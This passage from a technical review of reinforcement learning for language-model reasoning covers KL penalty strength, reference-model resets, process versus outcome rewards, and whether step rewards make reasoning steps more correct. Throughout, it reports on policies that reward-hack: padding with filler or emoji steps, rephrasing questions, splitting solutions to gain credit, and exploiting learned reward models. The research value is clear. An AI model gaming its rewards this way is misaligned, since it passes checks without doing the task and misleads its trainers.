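*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found a similar effect on length when it trained models to translate. With β at 0, responses first got shorter and later tended to get longer. But much of the gain in translation quality came before step 400, when the responses hadn't yet grown much. So longer reasoning was not the main source of the gain, at least in translation.

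#### What DAPO and Dr. GRPO measured

DAPO started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024. The researchers then added their changes one at a time:

- leaving solutions that hit the length limit out of the loss (36%),
- raising the upper clipping limit (38%),
- penalizing excessive length gradually (41%),
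- weighting all tokens equally in the loss (42%),
- sampling more problems and dropping those with all answers right or all wrong (50%).

None of these steps removes the KL penalty, so the 20-point gain isn't evidence for removing it. In the early runs, the policy's solutions to some problems became nearly identical. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops its update. The researchers raised the upper limit to 0.28, which let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise slightly more. This kept the solutions more varied, which a KL penalty also helps to do.

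Liu and colleagues set β to 0 throughout. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems, after 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs. Their method, Dr. GRPO, also removes GRPO's division by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards, which kept wrong answers from growing longer. The result shows that a model can train well without the penalty, but it doesn't show whether adding one would have helped or hurt.

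*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) with a stronger one (β = 0.04), using rewards that a program can check. The weaker penalty gave better results on three of four measures, by 0.7 to 2.4 points, and was 0.6 points worse on the fourth. With the stronger penalty, the model also wrote long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 training steps before recovering. Both settings included a penalty, so the comparison is evidence for a small β but not for dropping the penalty.

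### The case for keeping it

Other experiments did worse with little or no penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, training easily collapsed when the KL coefficient β was 0, and a value as small as 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the task may be the reason.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), on training reasoning models for unusually long periods, tried to keep the policy's output varied by using DAPO's techniques and adjusting the sampling temperature. These methods slowed the loss of variety, but a KL penalty worked better and was more stable. The paper also credits the penalty with reducing overfitting to misleading rewards. Even rule-based rewards can be misleading, as the rhombus example shows.

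*Where to Look* (2026) trains vision-language models to explore a scene until they reach a target viewpoint, and varies the KL coefficient β. The supervised model scored 24.8%. After single-turn GRPO, its score fell to 15.0% with β at 0.05 and to 9.4% with β at 0.01. Its decisions about when to stop also got worse as the penalty weakened.

The stronger penalty limited the damage here, but the model would have done better with no training at all. If the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction, a large β can only keep its performance close to the starting model's. In the satellite experiment, the weaker penalty did better, probably because the reward led to useful changes.

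The starting model may explain some of the disagreement. DAPO started from a base model, as did Liu and colleagues. Base models haven't had supervised training for the task, so there is less reason to stay close to them. ReFT and *Where to Look* started from supervised models that already did the task fairly well. But the starting model can't explain all of the disagreement, because PRIME used no KL penalty even though it started from a supervised model, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues successfully removed the penalty when training a distilled reasoning model.

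### Resetting the reference model

Periodically replacing the reference model is a compromise between keeping the penalty and dropping it. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term can increasingly dominate the loss during long training, which shrinks the policy's updates. To prevent this, the trainer makes a recent copy of the policy the new reference model and restarts the optimizer, clearing its running averages of past gradients. The divergence then starts again from near zero, and the policy can continue to improve.

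ProRL (2025), a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, uses the same procedure. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, explains that ordinary training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps as divergence from the reference accumulates and dominates the objective.

*DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference model every 400 steps over 10,400 steps of training, or 26 rounds. If these rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by 26, a β of 0.001 becomes about 0.00004 relative to the original model. This figure is only a rough guide, because real training rounds don't reach their optimum and GRPO's penalty leads to a somewhat different optimum.

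When the reference model is reset to the current policy during training, the KL penalty mainly controls how fast the policy drifts and no longer does much to preserve the starting model's language or general knowledge. Resetting is also risky once the policy has begun to exploit a reward, because the new reference model includes the exploit and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it.

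### Does the argument apply to learned step rewards?

Liu et al. and Zhao, Chen et al. both say the penalty matters with learned reward models, so their case for removing it doesn't extend to PRMs.

A good test of whether the KL penalty helps with a PRM would train the same policy on the same PRM at several values of β, including 0, and compare the accuracy and quality of the solutions. Such tests are hard to find. Pan and colleagues come closest. They report that β considerably affected stability and that 0.2 worked best "after some experimentation", but they don't give results for the other values.

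The indirect evidence is mixed. *Math-Shepherd* improved accuracy with a β of 0.04, but policies learned to exploit their PRMs with a β of 0.1 in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 0.001 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The experiments also used different PRMs, ways of combining the scores, and lengths of training, so they don't show which β would have been enough.

A KL penalty also may not keep the PRM reliable, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model, while the PRM's reliability depends on its own training data. In *Math-Shepherd*, the reference model's solutions were probably similar to that data. The PRM learned from solutions by models fine-tuned on GSM8K and MATH, and the policies started from models fine-tuned on similar problems. But a PRM trained on short solutions might be unreliable for a model that writes 10,000 tokens per problem, even before reinforcement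 learning begins.

A scorer can also be unreliable on text to which the reference model assigns high probability, such as filler like "Find known numbers", which is ordinary in a worked solution. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided this problem by using no learned outcome or step reward models for reasoning, because DeepSeek had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training.

### When filler still pays

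A simple calculation shows how little protection a typical penalty gives against padding. If the trainer adds up step scores and subtracts the penalty from the reward, an extra step increases the total as long as

score > β × log-ratio of the step.

For a filler step with a score of 0.9 and a β of 0.04, the KL penalty does not cancel the reward until the log-probability ratio reaches 0.9 / 0.04 = 22.5 nats. At that point, the policy makes the step about 5.9 billion times as probable as the reference model does.

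| β | Break-even log-ratio for a score of 0.9 | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 nats | 90 |
| 0.1 | 9 nats | 8,100 |
| 0.04 | 22.5 nats | 5.9 billion |
| 0.001 | 900 nats | about 10³⁹¹ |

The policy's probability can't exceed 1, so at β = 0.04, the filler always increases the return unless the reference model gives it a probability below one in 5.9 billion. Suppose a filler step has four tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 1%. If the policy writes the step every time, the log-ratio is 18.4 nats and the penalty is 0.74, so the step still adds 0.16 to the return.

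Repetition makes this worse, because after a long run of similar steps the reference model is also likely to predict another one, so the log-ratio of each new step becomes small. This may explain the emoji steps in Gao and colleagues' experiment, even though those steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20. At their β of 0.1, the reward for such a step exceeds its KL penalty until the policy makes the step three to seven times as probable as the reference model does.

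A larger β would prevent more of the padding, but it would also prevent useful changes. At a log-ratio of 2 nats, β would have to be 0.45 to cancel a filler step's score of 0.9. The same penalty would cancel the score of a correct and useful step with the same score and log-ratio, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on whether a step is useful. Changing how the trainer combines step scores, as Clip or the minimum does, addresses the padding more directly.

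GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, which changes the break-even point but doesn't necessarily give better protection. If a token in a filler step has an advantage of 0.62 and β is 0.04, the token keeps a net weight of at least 0.58, however far the policy has already drifted.

### Reward model over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect reward model before the true reward falls. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on labels from the gold model, optimized policies against the proxies, and measured the policies' proxy and gold scores.

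Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 nats and is back at its starting level by about 148 nats. The proxy's score can continue to rise for much of that time.

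They also tested whether a KL penalty improves this trade-off. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. It mostly acted like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their rewards were also for whole responses to general instructions, so the curve may differ for PRMs in mathematics.

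If the finding carries over, watching the true reward and stopping training in time could work as well as a penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly limited its use of learned preference rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps in its last stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

#### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may not help at any strength when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Enormous errors are still rare in this case, but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

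Suppose the reference model writes a worthless text with a reward of 1,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts raises its average reward by about 1. Its KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.04 is about 0.0002. If the reference model also writes texts with a reward of a million once in 10¹² attempts, the policy can get the same gain with an even smaller divergence. The policy can therefore get a high average reward while the quality of almost all its output is unchanged.

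If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimizing the reward under a KL penalty does improve true quality. The researchers measured the tails of several open reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so this failure may be uncommon in current practice.

A single PRM score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, but a sum of scores has no upper limit. Suppose the reference model gives each additional filler step a probability of one in a thousand. Long padded solutions are then rare enough that the total score still has a light tail. But at β = 0.04, each filler step that scores 0.9 multiplies the factor exp(R/β) in the formula for the best policy by 5.9 billion, which far outweighs the thousandfold drop in probability. The best policy therefore pads until it reaches the length limit. A light tail doesn't prevent this when β is below the break-even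 point, the value at which the two effects cancel.

### Signs that β is too small or too large

When β is too small, the training reward may keep rising while accuracy on held-out problems falls. With a PRM, the policy's scores may also rise under the PRM used in training but not under a different one. Solutions to the same problem may become nearly identical, as in DAPO's early runs, or the text may become repetitive or mix languages. In the worst case, accuracy collapses, as it did in ReFT.

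When β is too large, the reward levels off early while the divergence stays small. The KL term may account for most of the loss, as in *Scaling Up RL*, and solutions may not get longer even on problems that need more work.

A single symptom can be misleading, though. Training can stall because the KL penalty is too strong or because the policy has lost its variety, as Cui and colleagues suspected in PRIME, which had no KL penalty. Lowering β can't help if lost variety is the cause. If the solutions are still varied and the divergence has stopped growing, the penalty is the more likely cause. Nonsensical text isn't conclusive evidence that β is too low, since the satellite experiment produced it at the larger of its two β values.

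A more reliable way to choose β is to make short runs at several values and compare their held-out accuracy at the same KL divergence. If the accuracies match, the penalty only affects how quickly the policy reaches that divergence, and stopping training earlier can achieve the same result.

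## Do step rewards raise final-answer accuracy?

In most published comparisons, step rewards raise final-answer accuracy by a few percentage points on mathematics problems, with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters. The share of the gain that comes from the step rewards themselves is harder to determine, because the outcome-only runs used for comparison vary a lot in quality. If two runs stop after the same number of updates, the one with step rewards may also be ahead only because it learned faster, and the other might have reached the same accuracy with more training.

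### Early tests against a learned outcome reward

*Math-Shepherd* contains the best-known early comparison. It starts with Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on MetaMATH, an enlarged version of existing mathematics training sets, and compares three ways of training them further. The first is rejection sampling, which draws eight solutions per question and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. The second is PPO with an ORM's score as the reward at the end of each solution, and the third is PPO with a PRM's score as the reward at the end of each step. The table shows accuracy in percent with greedy decoding.

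| Training | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH | LLaMA2, GSM8K | LLaMA2, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 79.0 | 29.9 | 68.5 | 19.9 |
| PPO with ORM | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| PPO with PRM score per step | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

In the headline result, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, but PPO with an ORM accounts for 3.9 of those 6.2 points. Step rewards added the other 2.3 points, and they added 1.7 points on MATH. If the results being compared were independent, these differences would have standard errors of about 1.5 and 0.9 points, so neither is conclusive alone. But all four comparisons favor step rewards, so a small real gain is likely.

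The experiment has no PPO run that uses an exact answer check as the reward. The researchers had the correct answers, since rejection sampling depends on them, so a program could have computed what the ORM was predicting.

The PRM's advantage over majority voting also disappeared after reinforcement learning. Before training, choosing among Mistral's solutions with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After step-by-step PPO, the PRM gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote. The researchers suspect the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy.

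Pan and colleagues got mixed results with OPT-1.3B, a much smaller and weaker model. On GSM8K, using the maximum PRM score as the reward gave the best accuracy, a relative gain of 33%, while using the average or the minimum didn't help. On MATH, every version of the PRM reward lowered accuracy, while their ORM gave a relative gain of about 18%.

This is weak evidence about step rewards, because the PRM runs gave the model one combined score at the last token. The "ORM" was trained on PRM800K to predict whether a solution contained any wrong step, not whether its final answer was correct. Both rewards therefore came from human judgments of steps. The runs also differed in batch size and sometimes in the value model's learning rate. The MATH test had only about 500 problems, and the model solved few of them. At an accuracy of 5%, for example, a relative gain of 18% would be four or five more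 correct answers.

DeepSeek's first experiments with GRPO compared step rewards with outcome rewards on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model. Step rewards did better on both benchmarks. A learned reward model supplied the scores in both cases, so this comparison also lacks an exact answer check. Setlur and colleagues, citing this work, put the gain from automatically labelled process reward models at only 1–2% over outcome reward models and took that as a reason to doubt their usefulness.

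### What counts as a fair outcome baseline?

An experiment by Lightman and colleagues shows how much the outcome labels matter, although it concerns ranking finished solutions and not reinforcement learning. They used their large PRM as a stand-in for human annotators and trained smaller reward models on three kinds of labels for the same solutions:

- a label for each step, from the large PRM,
- a single label for the whole solution, also from the large PRM,
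- a single label from checking the final answer.

Step labels worked best at every dataset size. But whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked noticeably better than labels from the answer check, which marks lucky solutions like B in the pens problem as correct. Part of a PRM's lead over an ordinary ORM can therefore come from more accurate labels rather than from information about where the error is. Lightman and colleagues consider the PRM-labelled baseline more relevant because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky answers.

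The exact check doesn't have this disadvantage when reinforcement learning is judged by final answers, because the test also counts lucky answers as correct. It is the obvious baseline whenever the answers are available. Gao and colleagues used it and found little or no gain from step rewards with greedy decoding once they stopped the padding, while PRIME gained about 4 points over outcome rewards alone.

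### Faster learning and higher accuracy

Setlur and colleagues report the largest gains, which came from rewarding progress as measured by a separate prover policy. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, first on worked solutions and then on the models' own correct solutions. Starting from these fine-tuned models, one reinforcement learning run used only outcome rewards, and another added a learned score for each step's progress.

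With the progress scores, test accuracy rose by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. Both gains were over 7 points larger than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed only about a sixth as many samples. The strength of the baseline isn't entirely clear, because the paper defines the outcome-only objective with an exact answer match but calls the rewards in the experiments ORM (outcome reward model) rewards.

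Progress rewards also raised the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts, by over 7 points for every N up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained only on outcomes did worse than the supervised model. It had apparently become more reliable on some problems but tried fewer approaches. This suggests that progress rewards did more than speed up learning, since a less varied policy is less likely to find new solutions later.

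Their explanation is that an outcome reward lowers the probability of every step in a wrong solution, including the useful ones, while a progress reward can make the useful steps more likely. They tested the idea on a toy task in which a policy had to write a hidden sequence of tokens and earned a reward only for the complete sequence. With exact progress scores, the policy learned about ten times as efficiently and reached 100% accuracy after 350 iterations. The benefit disappeared when the prover was too weak or too strong.

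The type of score also mattered in the language model experiments. When the reward was a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, the policy learned to only rephrase the question, because a strong prover still succeeds from a rephrased question.

The sixfold reduction applies only to samples used in reinforcement learning, not to the rollouts needed to train the progress model, which can take a lot of compute. At 48 rollouts per solution, as in the earlier six-step example, labelling the roughly 440,000 solutions in *Math-Shepherd* would take about 21 million rollouts. Reusing the PRM in many training runs reduces the labelling compute per run, but a PRM that has to be updated as the policy changes is harder to reuse.

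### Tests from 2026

Two papers from January 2026 compare step rewards with GRPO and an exact answer check. Both take their step scores from the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels.

#### PRPO

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of a step term and an outcome term. The step term is the PRM's score minus 0.5, divided by 0.289, where 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The outcome term is the solution's reward minus the group average. If half of the solutions in a group are correct, and the rewards are 1 for correct and −1 for wrong, a step scored 0.9 gets an advantage of 2.38 in a correct solution and 0.38 in a wrong one. A step scored 0.3 gets 0.31 in a correct solution and −1.69 in a wrong one. Later step scores don't count towards earlier steps,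 so adding high-scoring filler doesn't raise the advantage of the steps before it.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 12,000 MATH problems and tested them on 500 others. PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, rewards a solution's worst step.

| Training | 1.5B model, accuracy (%) | 7B model, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer check only | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| GRPO with average PRM score added | 64.0 | 71.0 |
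| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| PRPO with average PRM score added | 66.0 | 70.6 |

On the smaller model, PRPO beats GRPO by 3.2 points, or 16 problems, and PURE by one problem. With early stopping, that model's GRPO run ended after two passes over the data and its PRPO run after eight. GRPO may have peaked early, but the early stop could also mean that the baseline was badly tuned. On the larger model, GRPO ran for nine passes and PRPO for four.

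Accuracy also depended heavily on how the reward was designed. PRPO splits a solution at up to five points where the model is most uncertain about the next token. Splitting solutions into equal parts instead lowered accuracy to 29.8%, and splitting them at random lowered it to 2.4%. When the PRM scores were normalized within each batch, accuracy peaked at 64.0% but dropped to nearly zero from the sixth pass. Training on the step term alone taught the 7-billion-parameter model to write short, meaningless strings.

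#### Save the Good Prefix

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPPO, which uses the PRM only to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error. The steps before it get partial credit of 0.5, while every step of a correct solution gets 1.

Suppose one of four solutions is correct, and 40% of the text in each wrong solution earns the partial credit of 0.5. The average rewards for the solutions are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the group average is 0.4. Tokens in the correct solution get an advantage of 0.6, the credited part of a wrong solution gets 0.1, and the rest of it gets −0.4. If all four are wrong, the credited parts get 0.3 and the rest −0.2, whereas GRPO with only an answer check would get no learning signal from the group.

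Crediting everything before the first error caused a new form of reward hacking. The policy split its solutions into many small steps, which put more of the text before the step with the error. To prevent this, the researchers withhold credit from a span at the end of the correct text as long as the problem statement. A wrong solution whose correct part is shorter than the problem statement therefore earns nothing.

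They trained three Qwen3 models and averaged accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO, answer check only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Answer check mixed with average PRM score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Credit for the share of correct steps | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
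| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average and scored higher on 21 of the 24 individual results. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, a student competition from February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. With VPPO, the same model solved 59.9% of AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.3% with GRPO. This is some of the better evidence for step rewards, because the baseline uses an exact check and the improvement is consistent in direction across models.

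A preliminary experiment in the paper is less convincing. For 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginnings of those attempts. The researchers take this as evidence that the beginnings are valuable. But with 32 continuations from each beginning, the model had up to 1,024 new tries per problem. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per try, it would succeed at least once about 3% of the time with 32 tries and about 64% with 1,024.

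#### The same method in different hands

Developers have mostly tested their own methods, so the closest thing to a replication is a paper that uses someone else's method as a baseline. One such baseline adds the average PRM score to the answer check. It beat GRPO for both models in the experiments of Ding and colleagues but lost to it for all three models in those of Liu, Yu and colleagues. The two groups used the same PRM, but their exact formulas, base models and training lengths differed. These differences seem to matter about as much as the gains each paper reports for its own method.

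Two other results held up partly. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, PURE again did better than an answer check alone, by 3.0 and 1.6 points. Giving credit for the share of correct steps had helped distilled and instruction-tuned models in its developers' tests, but it gained only 0.2 points on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and did worse than GRPO on both base models.

### Why step rewards might help, in theory

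One reason step rewards could help is that final-answer rewards are noisy. Suppose one version of an early step gives a 60% chance of success and another gives 50%. Each final answer is only right or wrong, so it takes about 200 solutions with each version before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error. An accurate score for the step would show the difference immediately.

The other reason is that step labels locate errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) formalizes this for training a verifier, a model that judges solutions. Outcome labels don't show which of a solution's n steps went wrong, and the paper derives that training with them takes about n / ln n times as many examples as training with step labels. That is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The result is about how much data a verifier needs, so it doesn't imply that a policy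 trained with step rewards will be more accurate.

Liu, Yu and colleagues prove a much larger gap for a policy. In their model, reasoning is a tree with H levels, and correct paths through it are rare. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning from final answers takes at least 2ᴴ/H samples, while learning from VPPO's reward takes at most H. For H = 20, that is about 52,000 samples compared with 20. The gap is so large because a policy in this tree almost never finds a correct path by chance, unlike a pretrained model that already solves a problem one time in ten.

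#### When outcome data are enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue that learning from outcome rewards need not be fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts with H steps each, and compare a learner that sees the reward for every step with one that sees only the total, R.

Their method first recovers step rewards from the totals. It looks for a function r̂ that assigns a reward to each step so that the sum over an attempt comes as close as possible to R, measured by the squared difference. The learner then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary algorithm for step-level data. With N attempts in the dataset, the error in a policy's estimated total reward is at most on the order of

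H^(3/2) · √( C · ln(|ℛ|/δ) / N ).

Here |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the dataset contains that action in that situation.

This can work if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes and then continue differently. In any one attempt, r̂ could be too high on one step and too low on the next, and the errors would cancel in the total. Across many such attempts, the same errors will appear in other combinations and no longer cancel.

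The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The dataset comes from one fixed policy and covers the situations and actions that the new policy will use.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The total is the sum of the step rewards.
- The future depends on the past only through the current situation.

"No harder" also allows for a factor that is a power of H, the number of steps. For a given accuracy, the bound on the number of attempts grows as H³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight. This is an upper limit, and the number of attempts actually needed may be much lower.

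Coverage is the weak point for language models because the situation is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that in the token-level setting, their coverage measure essentially becomes coverage of entire solutions. Suppose the new policy chooses the right step 90% of the time and the policy that wrote the data did so 50% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.8 for one step, but for a solution with every step right it is 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 with 10 steps and about 127,000 with 20. Learning from step rewards may need the same coverage, so the comparison with learning from final-answer rewards still holds formally, but both guarantees are weak when the ratio is this large.

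The third condition also excludes some of the information in human step labels. In the theorem, step rewards add up to the total reward observed as the outcome. A label that marks "4 × 12 = 46" as wrong in solution B isn't part of the final-answer reward, and it can't be inferred from any amount of outcome data from B. The theorem is about reaching high reward, so it isn't an argument against using step labels to get correct steps.

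Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any benefit of step supervision in experiments probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. They also prove that maximizing any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original reward. The chance of success itself doesn't have this property, which fits Setlur and colleagues' experience with policies that only rephrased the question.

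### Better value estimates without step labels

If the algorithm is the problem, a better one might capture much of the benefit without a PRM. PPO's value model is the obvious part to improve. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO's value models were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps.

VinePPO replaces the value model with rollouts by the current policy. It estimates the value of a partial solution as the share of rollouts from that point that reach a correct answer, the same number that serves as a soft label for a PRM. A step's advantage is the change in this share from before the step to after it.

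The rollouts always come from the current policy, so the estimates don't become outdated as the policy changes. The policy has no learned step score to exploit. The method changes how precisely training assigns credit, but the reward still depends only on the final answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported higher accuracy than PPO on GSM8K and MATH in less training time, despite the extra rollouts.

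VinePPO is a stricter baseline for step rewards than ordinary PPO or GRPO, because a PRM that beats GRPO may only be making up for the fact that GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. But VinePPO needs a known answer for each training problem, and it takes more compute as steps become longer or more numerous. It also provides no signal when every rollout fails, while VPPO's partial credit can still help in that case.

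### DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It says they rank solutions and guide search well, but it gives three objections to using them in large-scale reinforcement learning and reports that the benefits were small compared with the extra computation.

The first objection is that a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Later work supports this. PRPO failed completely with random step boundaries, and VPPO's policy exploited being allowed to choose its own boundaries. Both papers found workable rules for mathematics, where solutions divide fairly naturally into lines or numbered steps. Their experiments don't test whether the same rules would suit an essay or a legal argument.

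DeepSeek also had trouble telling whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels didn't scale. PRMs have improved since then, partly through the filtering that Zhang and colleagues introduced. VPPO's results suggest that a PRM can be useful even without reliable scores for every step, as long as it finds the first error often enough.

The third objection is that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it complicates the process. PURE and PRPO both support this objection for training on PRM scores alone. But "inevitably" seems too strong when the trainer combines the scores with an answer check and limits how they add up. VPPO improved on GRPO over about 300 updates without retraining its PRM.

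How much computation step rewards add depends on the setup. Ding and colleagues measured 80.8 seconds per update with the PRM, 73% more than the 46.8 seconds without it, even though the PRM ran on eight additional GPUs. Liu, Yu and colleagues put the time per update at about 1.1 times that of GRPO. Neither figure includes the time spent training the PRM.

None of these experiments reaches the scale DeepSeek was writing about. DeepSeek trained a far larger model for 10,400 steps, which gives a policy much more time to learn to exploit weaknesses in a PRM than 300 updates of an 8-billion-parameter model.

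## Do step rewards make the written steps more correct?

Rewards based on checking the steps usually make those steps more correct. However, the evidence comes mostly from grade-school arithmetic and chess, and the largest gains are on the metrics used as training rewards. Final-answer rewards sometimes improve the steps too, apparently when the model needs correct steps to reach the answer.

### Human ratings of solutions with correct answers

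Uesato and colleagues had people look for wrong steps in solutions that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote for GSM8K problems. They trained the model by expert iteration instead of PPO. In each round, the policy writes many candidate texts, a selection rule keeps the best, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the policy to imitate them. They compared three selection rules:

- Final-answer training generates 96 solutions to each problem and selects from those with the correct answer.
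- ORM training also generates 96 solutions but keeps the one that the ORM scores highest.
- PRM training builds a solution one step at a time. The policy writes 96 versions of the next step, the PRM picks the best, and this repeats for up to 15 steps.

Some policies started from a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions. Others, labeled "few-shot" in the table, started from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt. After training, each policy generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. Choosing with a reward model is called reranking.

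For each of ten combinations, raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers. Trace error is the percentage of these solutions with at least one wrong step, averaged over two raters. The range runs from the percentage that both raters marked as wrong to the percentage that at least one rater did.

| Start | Training | Final choice | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
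| Few-shot | Final answer | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Few-shot | Final answer | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Few-shot | ORM | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Supervised | None | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Supervised | None | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Supervised | None | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Supervised | Final answer | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
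| Supervised | Final answer | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Supervised | ORM | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Supervised | PRM | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

With majority voting, the few-shot policy trained on final answers got almost as many answers right as the supervised model, but its trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the supervised model. With ORM reranking, the rates were 12.4% and 4.4%. In one flawed solution, the policy is counting the children in a class with 30 boys. It repeatedly writes "There are 3 boys", then multiplies 3 by 30 to get the correct number of girls and reaches the right total.

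In the paper's results, policies trained on final answers had high trace error only if they had not first learned from worked solutions. The paper states that every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error, at best 12.4%. But the policy that started from supervised fine-tuning had a trace error of 3.7% after final-answer training and ORM reranking.

#### Reranking or training?

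Most of the improvement for the supervised model came from reranking. Choosing solutions with the PRM instead of a majority vote cut trace error from 11.4% to 3.5% without any reinforcement learning. Training on the PRM's choices and then reranking gave a trace error of 3.8%. The difference is less than one solution out of 200, so PRM training had no measurable effect on the steps beyond the effect of reranking. It did lower final-answer error from 14.1% to 12.9%.

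PRM training may still have improved the solutions that the policy writes before reranking. The raters didn't check any of those, so the experiment doesn't show whether it did. This matters to a developer who wants to generate only one solution per problem and so can't choose the best of 96.

Comparing two of the few-shot policies gives a better test of the training reward, because both used ORM reranking and they differed mainly in how they were trained. Replacing the final-answer rule with the ORM's choice in training lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

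Expert iteration also gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model than long PPO training does. Training ran for at most five rounds and reset the supervised policies to the supervised model's parameters before each round of imitation. The PRM chose between alternative versions of the same step, so the policy gained nothing by adding filler. The low trace errors don't show that a policy would keep writing sound steps after thousands of PPO updates on the same PRM.

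#### Why the ORM worked almost as well as the PRM

The ORM learned only from final answers, yet ORM training led to about the same trace error as PRM training. As the first section described, the ORM's scores agreed more with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern at the last step alone. At that step, the two kinds of label differ only for solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step, so the ORM gave many of these solutions low scores even though its training labels marked them as correct.

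The drop in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% with ORM reranking also supports this. Raters checked only solutions with correct answers, so a reward model that detected only whether the answer was correct should not have favored the ones with sound reasoning.

Lucky solutions like B in the pens problem are probably too rare in arithmetic to teach an ORM that wrong steps can be harmless.

#### How far the raters disagreed

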